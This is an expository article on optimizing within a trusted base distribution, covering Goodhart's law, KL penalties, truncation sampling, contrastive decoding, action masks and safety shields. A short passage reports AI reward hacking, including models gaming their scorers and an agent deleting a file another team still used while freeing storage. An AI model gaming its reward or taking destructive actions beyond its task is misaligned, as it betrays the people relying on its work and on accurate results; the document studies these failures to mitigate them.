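# Optimizing only within what a trusted base distribution permits

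## How optimization inside a permitted set works

Many artificial intelligence systems search for the option with the highest score. A large family of methods restricts that search to options that some trusted source of behavior already makes reasonably likely. A text generator may look for the best next word but skip words to which a reference model gives almost no probability. A program that learns medical treatment from hospital records may have to stay close to what the doctors in those records did. A company may train a chatbot to earn high ratings while a penalty keeps it near the model it started from. Researchers developed these methods in separate fields and under separate names, but the methods mostly share the same structure.

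The method has four parts. The *base distribution* gives a probability to each option and serves as the reference for what is acceptable. An option can be a token (a word or piece of a word), an action, or a whole course of behavior. The *proxy objective* is the score the system optimizes, which only approximates what its designers want. The *restriction rule* uses the base probabilities to limit the choice. The *optimizer* is the procedure that searches for a high score within that limit. It may be a sort over a short list, or weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself toward those that earn more reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The base distribution is often a policy too, such as an imitation of how people act, and the method depends on that base being trustworthy.

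### Why the highest score misleads

Optimization needs restricting only when the score is imperfect, as it usually is. Searching hard for the maximum of an imperfect score also means searching for options that it wrongly rates highly. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, where results track knowledge fairly well until students have such strong reasons to do well that some of them cheat.

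In the simplest case, the score is the true value X plus an independent error Z, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Picking the option with the highest score therefore selects partly for value and partly for error. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true value, so with equal variances half of the apparent gain is error. More optimization still helps in this case, but it can do harm when large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum and shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse outcome.

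A second mechanism is that a learned score can be inaccurate on examples unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the score will favor length without limit, and an optimizer will push answers past the point where length helps. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer) in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell, and they think this second mechanism caused most of the fall.

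Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial decision problems with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then dropped as optimization increased. This rate doesn't apply to deployed systems because it comes from toy problems with random rewards.

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's deployed models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes to small incentives in training. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score answers with mischievous creatures above similar answers without them. The models trained with it learned to mention the creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune further models.

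Goblins are a harmless shortcut, but others are less so. The safety firm Gray Swan tested AI agents for *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

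Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest why restricting a system to likely behavior can help: people choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behavior and picking a score that tracks the goal under that behavior. In the traffic simulator they used, a few self-driving cars help regulate a stream of human drivers, and average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives more or less normally. Reinforcement learning on average speed produced self-driving cars that blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrived.

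Human drivers almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp. A rule against behavior that is very unlikely under the base therefore blocks this trick, even if nobody anticipated it. Laidlaw and colleagues measured true performance as negative commute time, in thousands, so scores closer to zero are better. The base policy scored −2.28 and unrestricted optimization scored −57.38. Optimization with a penalty for leaving the base's usual situations and actions scored −1.15, about half the base's commute time. Training directly on the true goal scored −0.93. The −1.15 came from the best of several penalty strengths, and identifying the best one requires a measurement of the true goal, which a designer normally doesn't have.

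*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the general idea that typical outputs avoid extreme failures, and that optimizing too hard leads outside the typical range. The restriction keeps the optimizer where people had some reason to believe the score, but it doesn't correct the score itself. It can only work if options with badly wrong scores are rare under the base distribution.

### Five actions

A small example makes the parts concrete. A system must choose one of five actions.

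| Action | Base probability | Proxy score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 0.049 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 |

The score is right for A to D but badly wrong for E, so D really is the best action. The designer sees the first two columns of numbers but not the third, yet does know that the base is tolerable on average. The base takes E once in a thousand times, for an expected harm of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a mathematical treatment of one method in the family, similarly assumes an unknown cost whose average under the base is at most 1.

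An unrestricted maximizer picks E every time, and expected harm goes from 1 to 1,000.

Two quantities describe how far a policy has moved from the base. The *density ratio* of an option is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base. For a policy that always picks E, the ratio at E is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio when options come from the new policy, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Always picking E gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, and always picking C gives ln(1 / 0.15), about 1.9 nats.

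The *support* of a distribution is the set of options to which it gives a probability above zero. All five actions are in the support of this base, so a rule that only required the system to stay within the support would permit E.

### Three forms of restriction

A **plausibility set** contains only the options that pass a test on base probability, which the designer chooses. Options that fail are excluded, whatever their score. One common test keeps the options with at least one tenth of the top probability. Here the top probability is 0.50, so the threshold is 0.05. A, B and C pass, and the optimizer picks C, which has a score of 7 and does no harm. The test blocks E, but it also excludes D, which was harmless and better than C, because D's probability of 0.049 is just below the threshold.

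**A ratio cap** limits the density ratio of every option. The new policy can take any action in the base's support, but its probability of doing so can be at most a fixed multiple of the base's. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses this kind of cap to let an optimized policy depart from a safe one by a controlled amount. With a cap of 10 in the example, E can have a probability of at most 0.01 and D at most 0.49. The best policy under the cap gives D and E their maximum probabilities and C the remaining 0.50. Its expected harm is 10, ten times the base's.

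**A divergence budget** limits the policy's overall departure from the base distribution, measured as a single number, usually the KL divergence. Many methods instead use a *penalty*, maximizing the expected score minus a weight λ times the divergence. The best policy for a given weight is also the best one for some budget. With a KL penalty, that policy gives each option a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(score/λ).

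Because the divergence is an average, a policy can use all of the allowed divergence to make one option more likely. Suppose the limit is 1.9 nats, the divergence of a policy that always picks C. The policy with the highest expected score within that limit gives E a probability of about 0.37 and leaves the rest of the distribution close to the base. Its expected harm is about 370. A divergence penalty with a weight of about 14.8 produces the same policy.

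| Rule | Resulting policy | Expected score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the base | the base's own mix | 5.84 | 1 |
| No restriction | always E | 100 | 1,000 |
| Plausibility set, one tenth of the top | always C | 7 | 0 |
| Ratio cap of 10 | C 0.50, D 0.49, E 0.01 | 8.42 | 10 |
| KL budget of 1.9 nats | E about 0.37, the rest close to the base | about 41 | about 370 |

Each row depends on a chosen setting, and a tighter budget would do less harm, so the table is not a ranking. But the rows do show a difference in kind. A ratio cap also bounds the KL divergence, as Prinster and colleagues point out. A bound on the KL divergence does not cap the ratio in the same way, since the density ratio at E is 370 under the 1.9-nat budget.

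A threshold of one twentieth of the top probability would have kept D and still excluded E, but the designer can see no reason to prefer one twentieth to one tenth, or to one thousandth, which lets E back in. The problem is worse with a KL penalty. The three fixed policies to compare are following the base, always picking D, and always picking E. Always picking D beats following the base only if the penalty weight is below about 0.72, and beats always picking E only if the weight is above about 23.6, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

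The same thing happened in trained systems. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in four small grid games: a safe starting policy, one that exploits the flawed score, and one trained on the true reward. It tested whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. With a KL penalty and one of the two policy types tested, such a weight existed in all ten training runs of one game and in none of the runs of the other three. With the other policy type, it existed in about half the runs of two games and in none of the runs of the other two.

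### Safety, stability and fluency

The one-tenth rule in the example comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to produce readable text, not to make models safe. The method scores each candidate token by how much more likely a large language model makes it than a small one does, because the small model is assumed to show the same faults more strongly. Without the rule, this score has its own equivalent of action E. In one of the paper's examples, the token "NetMessage" has a probability of about three in a billion under the large model, yet it scores higher than the sensible continuation "1961". The one-tenth rule removes "NetMessage" and so prevents gibberish, but it still allows a harmful sentence made of likely words.

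Limits on divergence also serve two different purposes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, discourages each update from moving far from a *recent* version of the policy. Gao and colleagues rightly distinguish this from a KL penalty toward the *initial* policy. PPO's limit stabilizes training by controlling how fast the policy changes, but its reference point moves with the policy, so many small permitted steps can end up very far from the start. The KL penalty keeps the reference point fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason for fixing it, which is that a reward model built on samples from the initial policy stays accurate near that policy. The paper also notes that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

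Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records without trying anything new, also restricts the policy, but because the records contain too little information about actions nobody took. This is a problem even if the reward is correct. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance to their own work superficial. In their setting, there is plenty of experience to learn from, but the reward itself is wrong.

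When the purpose is safety, the base must represent behavior people would accept if the system simply copied it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, which samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution. The suggested base weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Prinster and colleagues likewise begin with a policy already known to keep risk within bounds. A formula can't make a base acceptable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers, notes that a KL penalty depends only on the policy and its reference, not on which answers are correct. The penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

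## Language model decoding: removing unlikely tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities. If u_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

P(i) = e^(u_i/T) / Σ_j e^(u_j/T),

where T is a setting called the *temperature*. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likeliest tokens, and higher ones spread it over the rest. *Decoding* is the step from these probabilities to an actual choice. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, while plain sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

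Neither extreme worked well for open-ended text in early models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a whole continuation with high probability, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They proposed removing the unlikely tokens first, then sampling from the rest. In terms of the five-action example, the model's prediction is the base distribution, and the remaining tokens are the plausibility set.

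### Why the small probabilities are the unreliable ones

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the gibberish on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have little probability but have too much in total. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tokens from it. Each odd token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, so the model has to continue from text unlike its training data.

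The mechanism is easier to see in n-gram models, an older kind of language model that counts how often each word followed a given short phrase. Most combinations never occur in the training text, so engineers *smooth* the model by giving every word a little probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that unsmoothed models write text that is coherent over short stretches, while models smoothed with a uniform distribution write nonsense. Once the sampler draws a word that only smoothing made possible, the resulting phrase has no counts, so the next word comes from smoothing too. On this view, cutting the tail of a modern model's distribution removes something similar to smoothing.

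*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the intuition as a theorem. Suppose the model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability, for some number δ. The true probabilities of the tokens that can occur sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens a total probability of at least e^(−δ). That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for any token that should never occur, so a sampler that keeps only tokens with a probability above 1 − e^(−δ) never picks one.

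If the model gives even one token half its true probability, the guaranteed threshold rises to 0.5, which would remove nearly every token. In practice, samplers use much lower thresholds, so they rely more on the intuition than on the guarantee. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that a threshold can't correct a wrong ranking, because if a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, any threshold that removes the bad token also removes the good one. They use "true" probability to mean, for lack of anything better, probability under the distribution that internet text comes from, where a lot of harmful text has a probability above zero.

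### Three places to cut

The common samplers differ in how they choose the set V of tokens to keep.

- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens.
- **Top-p**, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches p. V is the smallest set for which Σ P(x) ≥ p.
- **Min-p** keeps every token with P(x) ≥ b × P_max, where P_max is the probability of the likeliest token and b is a fraction the user sets, often 0.05 or 0.1.

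Each sampler then sets the removed tokens' probabilities to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, P(V), so that they add up to 1 again.

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p because no single k suits every context. After "She opened the", dozens of nouns are reasonable and a small k removes most of them. After "Barack", few tokens are reasonable and a large k lets in junk. Top-p adjusts to both cases, but high temperatures weaken it, because they flatten the distribution and the sampler needs many more tokens to reach the same total. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p for that situation. One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". These are the percentages for the four likeliest next tokens, with p = 0.9 and b = 0.1:

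| Setting | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | "sunshine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing removed | 98.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Temperature 3, nothing removed | 34.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Temperature 3 with top-p | 38.2 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Temperature 3 with min-p | 80.9 | 19.1 | removed | removed |

At a temperature of 3, the min-p threshold is a tenth of the top token's 34.4%, or 3.44%, and "water" falls just below it. Top-p keeps all four tokens and many less likely ones.

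Truncated sampling is a mild intervention because it restricts the choice of tokens without using a score to rank those that remain. Top-p divides each surviving probability by a total of at least p, so with p = 0.9 no token becomes more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely as it was before truncation. Among the five actions, top-p at 0.9 keeps only A, B and C, in their original proportions. This lowers the expected harm from 1 to 0 and the expected score from 5.84 to 5.63.

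### Contrastive decoding: a search inside the set

In 2022, Li and colleagues put an optimizer inside the plausibility set. Their contrastive decoding uses a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" from the same family, such as GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-2 small with about 100 million. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token. The amateur may see less of the preceding text, which makes its faults more pronounced.
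2. The method applies the one-tenth rule from the five-action example to the expert's probabilities. Min-p later used the same kind of test on its own, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.
3. Each token in the set gets the score log P_expert − log P_amateur. Every other token gets minus infinity.
4. A beam search keeps the five partial texts with the best total scores and extends them.

The "NetMessage" example shows why step 2 is necessary. The token's expert probability of 3×10⁻⁹ is almost 40,000 times its amateur probability of 8×10⁻¹⁴, and the logarithm of that ratio is 10.6, the highest score of any token. To score as high, "1961", with an expert probability of 0.1, would need an amateur probability of less than three in a million. When both probabilities are tiny, their ratio mostly reflects errors in the two models' estimates, so choosing the token with the highest score tends to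 select the one whose ratio is most inflated by error.

The score can also be too low for an obviously correct token. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into two tokens, and once the first is in place, both models give the second a probability near 0.99. The second token's score is therefore almost zero, lower than for some bad continuations. The plausibility set also corrects this problem. When the expert's most likely token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the set contains only that token and the score has no effect.

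Li and colleagues tested the restriction by removing it, with GPT-2 XL as the expert. MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human-written ones, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable, rose from about 18 to 200,000. A score for staying on topic fell from 0.69 to 0.23. Only lexical diversity improved, rising from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0, because incoherent text rarely repeats itself.

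With the restriction in place, optimizing did seem to help. Human raters preferred contrastive decoding to top-p for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse, and for fluency 1.4 times as often. Sampling from the same set according to the contrastive score, instead of maximizing it, lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.85. But the models dated from 2019 to 2022, and their text had faults that a small amateur model shared and exaggerated. Even then, the method didn't carry over to summarization, where the small model's most likely outputs were already good.

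### When the restriction does the work

Researchers later adapted contrastive decoding to models that take images as input, because these models sometimes describe objects that aren't there. The amateur in these versions is the same model with a damaged input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), for instance, adds noise to the image, on the theory that the model will then rely on what usually appears in such scenes. Subtracting the predictions made from the noisy image should remove the invented objects.

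These methods kept the one-tenth rule, and early tests again showed that they needed it. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) reports that the share of captions mentioning an absent object was 51.3% under plain sampling, 48.0% under VCD with the rule, and 51.9% under VCD without it. Removing the rule hurt the paper's own variant much less.

Those results don't show how much the contrast itself contributes. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, a NeurIPS paper, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested the rule without the contrast on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a cell phone in the image?" In one case the model gave "No", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling gets the question wrong 8.8% of the time. Even without the contrast, the rule removes "Yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2% (9.12%). Sampling then becomes equivalent to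 greedy decoding, and the model always answers this question correctly.

Yin and colleagues then ran three models on three sets of questions with the rule alone. On the easiest set, one model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.4%, compared with 86.6% for full VCD. Across the nine comparisons, the rule produced between about half and nine tenths of VCD's gain. They describe this as nearly all of the gain, which overstates several of the nine results. They also found that the contrast pushes answers toward "Yes", a second source of gains unrelated to hallucination. This raises accuracy where the model answered "No" too often and lowers it where the model already answered "Yes" too often.

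Yes-or-no questions are unusually favorable to greedy decoding, so the result may not hold for longer text. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, repeated the comparison on free-form captions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
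|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, including the one-tenth rule | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| One-tenth rule alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The rule alone beat VCD on all three models, and greedy decoding beat both. When Bendre and colleagues kept the rule but replaced the contrast with random noise of about the same size, the noise did better than VCD on LLaVA, at 51.4%. So a score that contributes nothing can appear to help if the plausibility set is tight enough, because the set has already removed most of the mistakes.

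A drift toward greedy decoding can't explain contrastive decoding's gain on the open-ended writing Li and colleagues studied. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text, greedy decoding had a MAUVE of only 0.05, against 0.92 for contrastive decoding. Still, the image results mean that anyone who optimizes inside a restricted set should also test the restriction by itself.

### What truncation adds at ordinary temperatures

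Plain truncation has no added score to obscure its effect, and most software that runs language models includes it. Researchers have disputed how much it helps, mainly in the case of min-p. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p at a temperature of 1.5 and only 0.7% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, the scores were 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p, so lowering the temperature improved accuracy more than switching to min-p did.

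Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence for min-p and found serious problems. The original analysis of human ratings omitted a third of the scores, those for plain sampling. They compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. After correction for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in one of the 12 comparisons. In a large sweep on GSM8K, they gave every sampler the same number of tries to find its best settings, and min-p's advantage mostly disappeared. With a second prompt format, it did better on 2 of 12 models. They limit their conclusion to the original evidence and their extensions of it, and they allow that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures.

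A more recent experiment explains both sets of results. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran thirteen open-weight models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 (typical defaults are 0.6 to 1.0). Under plain sampling, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they failed to give answers, not because they gave more wrong ones. They either ran on until they hit the length limit or stopped without a conclusion.

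Truncation helped where this collapse happened. La Rosa tested every sampler on four of the fragile models, and all of them raised accuracy at temperature 1.3. The best sampler for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7, though La Rosa picked the best after seeing the results. On six models that held their accuracy, no sampler showed a reliable gain over plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest difference was 3.3 points, though the data are consistent with a gain of up to 9.

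The experiment used only 50 questions per task and models of at most 12 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off, so its results may not hold for the largest current systems. But the pattern fits the original purpose of truncation. Removing the tail prevents a breakdown, so it does little for the accuracy of a model that isn't breaking down.

### The words people would have chosen

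Removing unlikely tokens has a drawback even when the output stays coherent, because people often use unlikely words. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often, using 5,261 human-written texts (fiction, news and Wikipedia articles). They computed five models' predictions at each position and checked whether truncation would have removed the token the writer used. Top-k with k = 10 would have removed about 18% of the writers' tokens, and either k = 50 or top-p at 0.9 would have removed about 8%. Truncation would have disproportionately removed content words, which carry most of the meaning.

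These tokens correspond to action D in the five-action example, a good option that falls just below the cutoff. How many of them the sampler loses depends on the rule. A fixed floor, which keeps every token with a probability above 0.0003, removed 4.2% of the human choices, while top-p at 0.9 removed 8.8%, although both kept about 90 tokens on average. The floor did better because it lets the set of allowed tokens grow very large where many words are reasonable and shrink where few are.

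Garcés Arias and colleagues also found that the share of human tokens a rule removes is close to the share of the model's probability it removes. Top-p at 0.9 cut about 8% of the probability and 8.8% of the human tokens. This seems to conflict with the older claim that models give the tail as a whole too much probability, since people here seem to use the tail about as often as the models predict. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that an average match doesn't show the individual probabilities are right. A model could give the tail the right total probability but still misjudge which unlikely words fit, which is what matters when a sampler has to draw one.

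### Likely text can still be harmful

The evidence suggests that removing unlikely tokens protects fluency and coherence when something such as a high temperature or a contrastive score would make the decoder more likely to choose them. Otherwise, the benefit is small.

Removing unlikely tokens does not in itself prevent harmful content, because the test depends only on probability. Suppose a model is writing a recipe for a poison, and the correct next ingredient has a probability of 95%, while a token that would begin a warning has 3%. Top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 both remove the warning and make the ingredient certain. Small changes in probability at each step can also accumulate over a long text.

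Truncation uses a language model's predictions only to judge which words belong together, and they are a reasonable guide to that. The difficulty is that this base distribution doesn't record what people would approve of. Blocking a token for any reason other than its low probability requires a different kind of test. Grammar-constrained decoding, for example, removes tokens that would break a required format, however likely they are.

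## Action masks and shields: removing actions by rule

Grammar-constrained decoding takes its permitted set from a rule, not from observed frequencies. Game-playing programs and robot controllers often do the same, using the rules of the game or a model of how the machine moves. In the five-action example, a rule that forbids E leaves D available, so the optimizer can reach a score of 8, the best harmless one. But writing that rule requires knowing that E is harmful, and the designer in the example doesn't know this.

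### Masking a policy

Some strategy games have so many actions that agents need help just to find a legal one. The agents that play Dota 2 choose from 1,837,080 actions, and a random pick is usually invalid, such as buying an item without enough gold. An *action mask* removes the invalid ones. The policy network computes a logit for each action, as a language model does for each token. The mask replaces every forbidden action's logit with minus infinity (in practice, a number such as −100,000,000) before the logits become probabilities:

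π(a) = m(a) e^(l_a) / Σ_b m(b) e^(l_b),

where l_a is the logit of action a, and m(a) is 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four equal logits. Each action has a probability of 0.25, and masking the third raises the others to 0.33. If the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, training changes the four logits in proportion to +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 without the mask, and +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33 with it. The third logit doesn't change under the mask because it no longer affects any probability. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, because in any given state the mask either keeps a logit or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

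They then tested masks in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which agents had up to 200 steps to harvest resources. Each action has eight parts, and the first specifies the map square of the unit that should act. Usually only two units can act, so a random square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but about 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. The usual alternative to a mask is to penalize each invalid action, and they tried four penalty sizes, including zero. The table gives the average return over four training runs. A return of 40 counts as solving the task.

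| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties failed on the larger maps because the agents rarely found a reward to learn from. Huang and Ontañón also tried drawing actions from the masked distribution while computing gradients from the unmasked one. These agents scored about as well or better, but their policies changed far more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the properly masked agents.

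The last column shows that the masked agents had only partly learned which actions were valid. On the largest map without the mask, they selected an invalid unit in about 150 of the 200 steps. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper drop in Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions. The strongest masked agent's return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the mask, while an agent that never had a mask scored 43.9. The mask had removed every invalid action during training, so the network got no training signal about validity. Huang and Ontañón's mask covered only two of the eight parts of an action, which may explain why their agents' performance fell less.

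Zabounidis and colleagues also explain why training without a mask is slow. A network shares parameters across situations, so each failed attempt to descend in a corridor, where there are no stairs, makes descending less likely at staircases too. In Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% before it recovered. When they also trained the masked network to predict which actions are valid, its predictions could replace the mask, and it scored 43.2. A masked policy trained without an addition like this is safe to use only with its mask.

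### Looking ahead

A game's mask can check whether each action is legal now, but safety often depends on what happens later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 liters. Water flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 liters per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

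Suppose the tank holds 96 liters and the controller opens the valve. One second later the level is at most 98, so a check for immediate harm permits the action. But leaving the valve open for another second could bring the level to 100, and closing it would break the three-second rule, so the controller has no safe action left. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 liters, so the controller should never open the valve when the level is above 93 liters.

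Alshiekh and colleagues compute such limits automatically and call the resulting filter a *shield*. The construction has five steps:

1. The designer writes a safety specification in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, G(level < 100) means that the level is below 100 at every step.
2. The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified model that includes everything the environment might do, such as any inflow from 1 to 2 liters. It can leave out probabilities and whatever has no bearing on safety.
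3. An algorithm combines the two into a game. The controller picks actions, and an opponent picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The algorithm finds the *winning region*, the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. It starts with every state that meets the specification and deletes those in which each available action might lead outside the set. A deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this until nothing changes.
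5. In each state, the shield permits only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region.

The guarantee follows by induction, because a system that starts in the winning region always has a permitted action, and every permitted action keeps it in the region. The shield also blocks no more than it has to, because each blocked action would, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, create a risk of violation whatever the controller did next.

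In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses the same kind of check in simulated hypersonic flight, allowing only actions that are safe for one step and lead to states from which safe flight can continue.

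### Replacing, projecting or masking

There are several ways to enforce a safe set once a designer has one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into three types. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a backup controller. *Projection* moves it to the nearest safe action. Masking lets the policy choose only from the safe set, which is simple for a list of actions but harder for continuous quantities such as steering angles. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, offer several continuous masks, including a *ray mask* that shrinks the full range of actions toward the center c of the safe set:

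new action = c + (d_safe / d_full) × (a − c),

where d_safe and d_full are the distances from c, in the direction of the proposed action a, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range.

Suppose steering commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from 0 to 0.5 are currently safe, so that c is 0.25.

| Proposed command | Replacement | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
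| 0.7 | random, 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | random, 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ray mask changes even safe actions, but it keeps different proposed actions distinct. Projection replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which lies on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors can leave the search without a solution.

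They compared the three types on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three prevented every violation, while unprotected agents kept violating the limits even after training converged. On the drone task, random replacement earned the most reward on average. Penalizing each intervention improved both replacement and projection. The comparison put masking at a disadvantage because the continuous mask they used could handle only box-shaped safe sets centered on the full range of actions.

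Stolz and colleagues' masks work with any convex set whose center and edges can be computed. The table gives average returns for two of these masks, alongside random replacement and ordinary PPO. In the second, the *generator mask*, the policy chooses a point in a cube, and a linear formula converts that point into an allowed action.

| Task | Share of actions allowed | Plain PPO | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
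|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Drone, two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Drone, three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot with a power limit | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

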